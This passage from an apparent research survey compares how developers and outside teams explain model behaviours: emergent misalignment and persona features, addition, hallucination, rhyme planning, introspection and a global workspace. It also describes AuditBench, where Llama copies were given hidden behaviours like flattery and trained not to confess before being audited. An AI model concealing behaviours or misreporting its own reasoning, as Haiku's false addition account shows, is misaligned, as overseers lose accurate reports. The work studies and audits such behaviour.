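where $z$ is the feature's activation in the model being trained and $z_{\text{base}}$ its activation in an unchanged copy. The penalty is zero unless the feature exceeds its original level, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it stricter. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty works the other way round.

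Without the penalty, 40% of answers on a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, the figure was 21%, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. At 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Blocking the same 20 features with an intermediate penalty also worked beyond finance, reducing misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Blocking random features, or simply those that had risen most, worked less well or not at all.

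Steering shows that a feature can produce misalignment. Blocking the feature is a more demanding test because it shows whether misalignment can develop without it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Freezing the layers after the one with the SAE did not prevent this, but replacing that layer's activations with those of the original model did. A new search also found other features in the layer that could control the behaviour. The original 20 features are therefore a major part of the mechanism, but a model can become misaligned without them.

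In December 2025, OpenAI published *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, which used the same GPT-4o SAE to study features that become less active after fine-tuning. It found that fine-tuning on bad advice suppresses features related to explaining and advising. The feature that decreases most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active where the assistant's turn begins. Restoring it reduced misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Reducing the advice-related features in the original model usually did little to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it.

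In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, published in August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn found both patterns in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen and Google's for Gemma, so they did not have to train their own. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which produced misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35%. In all four models, fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

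Of the 126 features selected for steering, 25 made an aligned model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In Llama, strengthening one feature related to the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether steering with almost any feature would cause misalignment. For three of the models, they steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that had changed most. The random features produced misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20% on average, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for features selected by meaning. This makes it unlikely that steering causes misalignment merely by disturbing the model.

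They then asked which texts the persona features come from. Here the lack of data did limit them, because Meta, Alibaba and Google have not published what they pretrained these models on. The researchers used a million web pages from an open collection instead. Pages about villains, domination and manipulation activated the features most. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, even after a language model had tidied them into questions and answers. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages did cause misalignment, at rates of up to 10.83%. The researchers could not tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference.

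OpenAI could have searched GPT-4o's pretraining data for such texts, but in its June 2025 paper it used public datasets to interpret the features. An outside group could come close to searching a model's own training data with Olmo 3, because its developer publishes that data and Neuronpedia lists SAEs for the model. Removing the suspect pages and retraining would give stronger evidence, but Vetter and colleagues say this was beyond their computing budget.

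### Comparing the dates and the evidence

| Study | Date | Model | Dictionary | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | June 2025 | GPT-4o | New SAE, 2.1 million features | Steering in both directions |
| Soligo and colleagues | About the same time | A small model | None | Adding and removing one direction |
| Arditi and Chen | Done in May 2025, released by September | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | New SAEs, 131,072 features | Steering, switching off ten features |
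| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | February 2026 | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | Existing SAE | Blocking 20 features during training |
| Vetter and colleagues | August 2026 | Four models, up to 27B | Existing SAEs | Steering in both directions, with random features as a control |

The first causally tested explanations came within about four months of the first report, from both OpenAI and researchers working on other models. Being GPT-4o's developer therefore gave OpenAI little or no lead in finding one. For the 2026 rows, researchers started from the published mechanism and studied how to block it or where it came from, so the intervals of 12 and 18 months are not lags in explaining the behaviour.

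Weights still matter. Every team in the table had the weights of the model it explained. Betley's group, which could only fine-tune GPT-4o from outside, found the behaviour but could not have run any of these tests on that model. However, the case shows that having a particular model's weights matters little when the behaviour also occurs in models that anyone can download. Emergent misalignment occurs even in very small models, which are cheap to retrain and test many times. This may have offset OpenAI's larger budget.

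The choice of open model can still matter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds that their susceptibility to emergent misalignment spans almost the full range of the paper's measure. An outside team that picked a resistant model would have had little misalignment to explain. The paper also notes that two of the models, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, lost more than five percentage points of general ability in fine-tuning, so some of their poor scores may reflect that loss rather than misalignment.

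The SAEs' contribution is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues tried both SAEs and simpler methods of finding directions, and say they made progress faster with SAEs. But Soligo and colleagues used one of the simpler methods and had a tested direction at about the same time. The main benefit of the SAEs here was probably that they broke the change down into recognisable parts, such as sarcasm and toxic speech, rather than that they made the first causal test possible.

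OpenAI's main advantage was breadth. Within the same four months, it covered nine kinds of training data, models with and without safety training, reinforcement learning, and mixtures of good and bad data. Outside researchers reached a similar breadth only after several groups had contributed. The later outside studies have stronger causal evidence, since they add random-feature controls and the blocking experiment. This is partly because they could build on OpenAI's results.

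Emergent misalignment was also a fairly easy behaviour to explain, as Wang and colleagues point out. Others had already identified it, a language model could detect it in the answers, and suitable prompts existed. The change came from a short fine-tuning run, so the models before and after were similar enough to compare with one SAE. A developer's advantages might matter more with a behaviour that emerges gradually over months of training, because outsiders usually can't see intermediate versions of the model.

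### Addition

For three of the behaviours in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers had already published related work on open-weight models. One is addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (October 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each cover some problems. The paper identifies which problems activate each neuron and which answers the neuron makes more likely, then classifies it by the rule that fits. For instance, one neuron in layer 30 promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05" most strongly, and one of its rules is that the result lies between 4 and 6.

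No such neuron could add two numbers alone, but if many of them each boost a range or a pattern of answers, the correct answer can receive the largest total boost.

Five months later, in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues showed how rules of this kind connect inside Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. Anthropic describes this as extending the bag of heuristics to a "graph of heuristics".

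The Claude study also found that the model uses the same addition-table entry in texts that contain no visible sum. In one list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal began, or 1995. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active there, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as the sum of 9 and 9 does.

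They then asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph did not show this procedure, so Haiku's explanation was wrong.

The extra findings came more from the method than from access to Claude's weights. Small open-weight models can add two-digit numbers, and anyone can search for other texts that activate one of their neurons. The method's new part was a dictionary whose features connect across layers, and by August 2025 outside researchers had such dictionaries for two open models. Neither explanation came soon after models learned the task, since GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers in 2020.

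### Familiar names

Another case is how a model recognises whether it knows about a person. In late 2024, researchers studied how Gemma 2 recognises known entities, such as people and places. They used SAEs that Google had already published, so they did not have to train their own.

Lindsey and colleagues connected this recognition to hallucination, in which a model makes up false information. They tested Haiku with an invented name, Michael Batkin. Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when it was given the text without the usual chat format. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku replied that it could not find a record of him.

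A model trained to continue text will naturally guess, since a sentence of this kind nearly always ends with a sport. Fine-tuning has to teach the assistant not to guess. The graphs indicate that Haiku declines to answer by default in a chat. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress that default and let the model answer. Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin made the model invent a sport for him. The model can therefore hallucinate when a name seems familiar but it has no facts about the person.

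Anthropic's contribution was a circuit linking recognition to the decision to answer. Having a production assistant helped, because models learn during fine-tuning to decline to answer. But Gemma 2 also has a chat version, so people without access to Claude could study the behaviour too. The open-model work was about four months ahead on recognition, though Anthropic was first to find the circuit.

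### Two-step questions

The Dallas question introduced at the beginning has a similar history. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that models reason in two steps, to a degree that varies with context. Some of that evidence came from open-weight models in 2024. The Claude study added a graph of the steps for one prompt and tested the graph's parts separately.

| Features suppressed | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
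|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" hardly changes | "Austin" becomes less likely |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" weakens | Words that are not capitals |

Suppressing "Dallas" led the model to produce other state capitals, which is good evidence for two separate routes that meet at the answer. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, suppressing "Dallas" would not be expected to produce other capitals. The swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" also worked with places that are not US states, although these needed a stronger intervention.

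The two-step case also allows a rough comparison of old and new tools at the same developer. In the Kobe Bryant example of May 2024, Anthropic's researchers could not show how one feature led to another, because their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only one layer. Ten months later, they could show this with cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic had access to its models' weights both times, so access can't explain the difference. The model had changed and the team had more experience, but most of the improvement probably came from the tools.

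When the tracing library came out in May 2025, nine weeks after the Claude study, Anthropic reported that the library's developers had already used it to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B. This mixed team had Google's published transcoders and an example to follow, so nine weeks is a generous estimate of how fast outsiders can work. The Gemma work does show that tracing a two-step answer required neither Claude's weights nor a large model.

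### Are the pairs independent?

Developers and outsiders read each other's work, so neither side's speed is entirely its own, which weakens all these comparisons. OpenAI studied a behaviour that outsiders had discovered and used their prompts. In its paper, OpenAI thanked Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, and Jack Lindsey, who mentored Arditi and Chen, for their feedback. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took their training data from OpenAI's study and modelled their search for features on it, and Vetter and colleagues used OpenAI's method with Arditi and Chen's SAEs. Anthropic's work on addition built on the earlier paper.

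A team that comes second can borrow a method that works, and its dates will then make it look faster than it would have been alone. It may also give up, as Arditi and Chen did, and leave a thinner record than it could have produced. The 2026 studies provide almost no evidence of how quickly outsiders would have found the persona features if OpenAI had published nothing.

The results from mid-2025 allow a fairer comparison because OpenAI, Soligo and colleagues, and Arditi and Chen all started from the same public report. Arditi and Chen did their experiments the month before OpenAI's paper appeared. The teams may have heard about each other's work before then through colleagues they had in common, but Arditi and Chen still had to train their own SAEs and run their own steering experiments on Llama and Qwen.

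Borrowed methods also raise the risk of shared mistakes. Most of these studies use prompts from Betley's group and have a language model grade the answers, so if this test is misleading, they could all be wrong in the same way. Vetter and colleagues note that critics consider this kind of test unrealistic and sensitive to its settings. Differences between the studies reduce the risk. Soligo and colleagues found their direction without an SAE, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu reported results on prompts they had not used to choose features, with two other models as judges. Four of the models come from companies other than OpenAI, and the same kinds of feature appeared in all of them.

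For the three behaviours in Claude, it was mainly Anthropic that relied on open-model research, rather than the reverse. Others had already shown that models add with simple rules and reason in two steps, which may have saved Anthropic time. If so, its results can't count as independent discoveries, and its dates understate how long the explanations took from start to finish. The earlier researchers could not have borrowed from the Claude study, because their work came first, and they used weights that anyone could download.

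## Attempts to reproduce developer findings on open-weight models

Rhyme planning is the remaining behaviour from the Haiku study with a counterpart in open models. Anthropic published its account first, and other researchers then looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models. The question of whether findings hold for open models also applies to two newer claims about Claude, one on introspection and one on a "global workspace".

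### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line. A model that writes one token at a time could instead write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme only near the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

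The researchers tested this by steering Haiku at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these endings did not rhyme, such as "green" after a first line ending in "light". In the example where they varied the position, steering worked only at the line break.

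The claim is that Haiku both represents a particular word in advance and writes the line to lead up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may have written the others without planning ahead, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have lacked features for the words Haiku planned.

### The same approach on Qwen3

In April 2026, thirteen months after the Haiku study, Hanna and Ameisen published their search for planning in five Qwen3 models. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

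For example, a model given the text "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model was planning forward. It was planning backward only if the representation also caused it to write "is" before "Austin", which is unlikely, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

The simplest test was whether models chose correctly between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun first. All five models wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that required it, but only the 14B model did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar task, models below 14B wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog" even though they could work out how many dogs were left.

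In the 14B model's graph, a feature for accountants activates other features that promote "an". Switching off planning features like this one made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying their activations by five in cases the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. The 4B and 8B models therefore seem to have an early form of the mechanism that is often too weak to decide the output.

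Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen took 985 first lines on 43 topics, all written by Qwen3 32B, and had each model add a second line. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". Its graphs show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend to the first line and copy its rhyme sound.

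To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and activated those for a different sound. The 14B model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That effect is fairly strong, given that the model rhymes only 60% of the time without intervention and that the automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them.

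The test for backward planning gave a weaker result. The researchers took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model fill it in. If steering had shaped the line to lead to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line, but it did so about equally often after both. Results for the 8B and 14B models leaned slightly in the expected direction. A small minority of couplets also involved features for a specific upcoming word, such as a "night" feature active before "in the night", but these features help produce a short phrase rather than a whole line.

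Because Ameisen works at Anthropic, this study cannot show how well an independent team would have done. But his involvement makes it unlikely that inexperience with the method caused the weak result.

### Simpler tests on 23 models

In January 2026, Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with simpler methods in *What's the Plan?*. They point out that the evidence from Haiku consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that CLTs are resource-intensive and hard to replicate. They tested 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the four authors work at Google DeepMind, Gemma's developer, so the team is mixed for Gemma but made up of outsiders for Llama and Qwen.

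For each rhyme sound, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines that ended in that sound. To steer from "-ick" words to "-ain" words, for instance, they would use the difference between two such averages, slightly enlarged:

$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ick}}\right)$$

They then added $s$ to the activations at one token near the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

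They also checked whether the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left, so any tendency towards the rhyme had to come from the remaining words. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

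From these results, Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1 billion parameters. Much of their apparent disagreement with the Qwen3 study is over how strong an effect has to be to count as planning. For instance, Maar and colleagues report that steering changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. They looked for a shift in frequency, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether models reliably choose the right article. Maar and colleagues also used only questions that most of a group of small models could answer, and they began each prompt with two examples of correct articles.

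The couplet tests also differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues' test can detect such a contribution, but that contribution may come from the last few words alone. For example, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely even if the model hasn't planned the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen also observed planning over short phrases.

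There is better evidence that some open models represent an answer in advance. Maar and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that there had been 7 keys and 4 were lost, then had it continue "Now there". It would normally write "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The model never wrote "1" when the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead, so the change in the verb alone does not explain the change in the answer.

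The open models did less well on the most distinctive part of the Haiku claim, planning for particular words. When Maar and colleagues steered between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger.

### From the last word to the line break

Steering on the last word of the first line is also a weaker test of planning, because even a model that improvises must look back at that word when it needs a rhyme. If researchers change the word's representation from "-ick" to "-ain", an improvising model will rhyme with "-ain" as well. Steering at the line break, where Haiku's planned words appeared, is more informative.

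Steering on the last word affected every model Maar and colleagues tested, but steering on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They found a matching difference in sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. One Gemma 2 9B feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme. It is not active on the line break after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to plan. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words, but it is no more active on the following line break than on words with a different rhyme.

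In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui examined this difference in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui are at Stanford, so they are closer to being independent outsiders than either of the earlier teams.

Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a couplet's final word from the activations at one token, either the line break or the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the line-break probes were more accurate, and the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen3 and Llama models also had clear gaps, but the gaps in the smaller ones were too small to distinguish from zero.

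A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at one token with those from a different prompt. For example, they ran the model on a line ending in "fright" and inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear". If the second line rhymed with "fear", the inserted activations had influenced the choice of rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

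| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, as if the model had moved the information from the last word to the line break. Probes also found rhyme information at the line break in the largest Llama and Qwen3 models, but those models kept relying on the last word. A study that used only probes would probably have reported planning at the line break in all three families.

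Ma and Rui traced the transfer of rhyme information in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that carry the rhyme to later words and account for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. Anthropic's graphs of Haiku leave out how attention heads carry the rhyme because they treat the attention patterns as fixed.

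The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But Ma and Rui found the same contrast between the largest models of the three families when they repeated the comparison with steering vectors and ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break in Gemma 3 27B succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in the most responsive layers.

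### Why the results came late and were only partial

The three studies appeared 10 to 14 months after the Haiku study, while two-step reasoning, an easier case, took about nine weeks to reproduce in Gemma 2 2B. The three studies' publication dates probably exaggerate the delay. Hanna and Ameisen mention a 2025 version of Maar and colleagues' work, so that project had results well before January 2026. Hanna and Ameisen's paper also went through a conference, whereas Anthropic published the Haiku study on its own website.

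A shortage of feature dictionaries explains part of the delay. Researchers needed transcoders to repeat the Haiku study on Gemma 3 27B with attribution graphs, and Google did not release them until December 2025. But the simpler tests needed no dictionary, and both Gemma 2 9B and Google's SAEs for it were available before March 2025. Someone could have tested steering at the line break in that model within weeks of Anthropic's paper. Computing time was not much of an obstacle, since the finished Qwen3 experiments take about a day on one processor.

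The time more likely went on human work, such as choosing the project, building datasets and deciding what counts as planning. Dictionaries may have mattered more for the original discovery. Anthropic's researchers had expected the model to improvise, and they used the graph to find where to look. Maar and colleagues could use a simple average because they already knew which token to steer and what effect to expect.

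Model size is one plausible explanation for the partial result, but it doesn't fit every model. Larger Qwen3 models planned better, and the line break became important in Gemma 3 somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. However, Llama 3.1 70B does not use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen and Llama models merge a comma and a line break into one token, while Gemma models keep them separate, yet Gemma 3 12B shows no effect. Some other difference in design or training must matter, but nobody has identified it.

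Two Gemma models use the line break in a similar way to Claude, so at least that part of the mechanism is not unique to Claude. Researchers have not shown as clearly that an open model plans a particular word and that this plan shapes most of a line. Claude Haiku may be better at this, or the difference may come from the methods. Anthropic steered with individual features from a very large dictionary, while the other teams mostly steered with averages or with features for sounds.

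One of Maar and colleagues' tests could help to decide between these explanations without access to Haiku's weights. For as long as Anthropic offers the model, an outsider could have Haiku write couplets, remove the first line and the final word of each, and ask Haiku to complete what remains. If Haiku found the intended rhyme much more often than the open models do, that would suggest it prepares its lines more thoroughly. The test would not reveal the mechanism, but it would compare Haiku and the open models on the same measure.

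### Introspective awareness

In October 2025, Anthropic published evidence that some Claude models can detect changes researchers make to their activations. A model's statements about itself are hard to interpret because it may be repeating what people write about their own minds. Haiku's false account of how it adds is an example. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the later version of the study, deals with this through concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept and ask the model about its internal state. Because they chose the concept, they can check the answer.

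In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers use a prompt to tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A language model grades the answers, with separate instructions for judging whether the tested model claimed to detect something and whether it also named the right concept. The distinction matters because an injection could make a model more likely to answer "yes" without giving it any information about its own state, but that would not as easily explain how it named the right concept.

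The Anthropic study concludes that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested, did best, which suggests the ability may improve as models become more capable. The study acknowledges that injection puts a model in a situation it would not meet in training or ordinary use.

About four months later, *Latent Introspection* (2026) reported that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open Alibaba model for programming, can detect earlier injections. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers injected a concept while the model processed earlier text and stopped before asking about it, so the model had to detect traces that the injection had left behind.

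When the researchers simply asked whether they had injected a concept, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone reading only the answers would have concluded that the model had not detected the injection.

Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, and the best of 24 combinations in a four-by-six design reached 84.0%. Guessing would give 50% if half of the trials contained an injection. Chance usually inflates the best of many results somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 50% and 84.0% unless there were very few trials. More limited tests on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B showed signs of a similar effect.

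These results support Anthropic's general claim that language models can detect injected concepts. They don't show how open models compare with Claude, because the tasks and prompts differ. The prompt's effect on the results also complicates Anthropic's suggestion that more capable models introspect better, because a weaker model might contain the same information but report it only with a more helpful prompt.

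This finding was probably quicker to reproduce than rhyme planning because the method is simpler. Concept injection requires a model's weights and an activation pattern for each concept, which researchers can obtain by recording and averaging activations. It does not require a feature dictionary, so teams could choose almost any open model they were able to run.

### A global workspace

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a broader claim about what models can report (*A global workspace in language models*, 2026). In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that many specialised brain processes work separately, and that people become aware of information when it enters a shared space that all these processes can access. In the technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have a small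 set of representations with a similar function. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

To find these representations, they developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an internal state disposes a model to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the residual stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The lens averages the Jacobian over tokens and over a thousand prompts:

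$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ converts it into the form that the last layer uses. The model's output step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts identifies what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its role in one text.

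In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" as the top word in several layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. When the model had to calculate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

The researchers swapped these representations to test whether they affect what the model reports. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had picked a sport and was about to answer "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

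In a more demanding test, the researchers split ordinary concept vectors into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping the first part put the new word in the top five 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is strong evidence that a small part of a concept's representation has most of the influence on what Sonnet 4.5 reports.

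It also suggests how introspection might work. When Gurnee and colleagues injected the lens direction for "lightning" into the user's message, Sonnet 4.5 reported lightning when asked about injected thoughts but did not mention it at other points. Across many concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials. The rest of a concept vector rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength. These causal tests partly explain the behaviour about nine months after Anthropic first reported it, though in a different Claude model from the two that did best in the first study.

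Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are also closed models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain. They can judge how accurate the comparison with the brain is, but rerunning the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 would require access to its weights.

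Outsiders could start working with the lens on open models almost immediately, whereas for circuit tracing they had to wait nine weeks for a library. The paper points readers to results for open models on Neuronpedia. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The lens is also cheap to compute, because it requires no dictionary training. With one backward pass (a calculation that traces an output back through the model) for each of the $d$ numbers in the final residual stream, the cost is roughly

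$$C \approx 2\,N d P T$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $P$ the number of prompts and $T$ the number of tokens in each. For Gemma 3 27B, whose width is 5,376, a thousand prompts of 100 tokens would take about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is about 16 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed, or $48 at the price assumed earlier. The prompt length is an assumption, and real software would probably be slower, but even ten times this cost would be within reach of most university groups.

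Testing whether an open model has a workspace would require repeating the swaps on that model and comparing the two parts of each concept vector at equal strength. Readable words from a lens are not enough to establish this, just as a successful probe is not enough to establish that a model plans at the line break. It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic has run these tests yet. They are worth running on several model families, because Gemma, Llama and Qwen models differ greatly in rhyme planning.

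## An experiment that varied internal access on the same models

The studies of rhyme planning and introspection, like the paired cases before them, compare teams that worked on different models with different tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) kept the models and the investigator the same and changed only the investigator's tools, some of which gave access to the models' internals. They measured how often the investigator found a hidden behaviour within a fixed amount of work. Their experiment is the closest thing so far to a controlled test of whether internal access speeds up such work, although it did not measure the explanation lag itself.

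Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its Fellows programme, but a well-funded outside group could also have made the models, which are altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained copies of Llama to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others depend on context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws.

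The researchers trained each behaviour into the models in one of two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described a fictional AI system with the behaviour, and the researchers then told Llama to act as that system.

Many of these models confessed to their planted behaviour when questioned. In their online summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on demonstrations and 51% for models trained on documents. They therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates conversations from which the confessions have been removed. In KTO, it also learns from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting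 them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model working as an autonomous agent. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model judged whether any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one of these tools:

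| Type of tool | What the agent could add to chat |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Supply the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's message, have it continue plain text, or read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program |
| Black-box with a helper | Use any of the first three methods with prompts written by a second language model, 20 or 100 at a time |
| White-box | Read SAE features, the logit lens or an activation oracle, or steer the model in one of two ways |

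The logit lens shows which words already score highest at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total.

### What internal access added

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three tools with a helper did best, at 58.0% for continuing plain text, 53.2% for writing the user's message and 51.6% for supplying the first words. Without the helper, the same three methods scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat, so the improvement came from trying many varied prompts.

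White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models. The table compares the average of the five white-box tools with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than one point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
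| Demonstrations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

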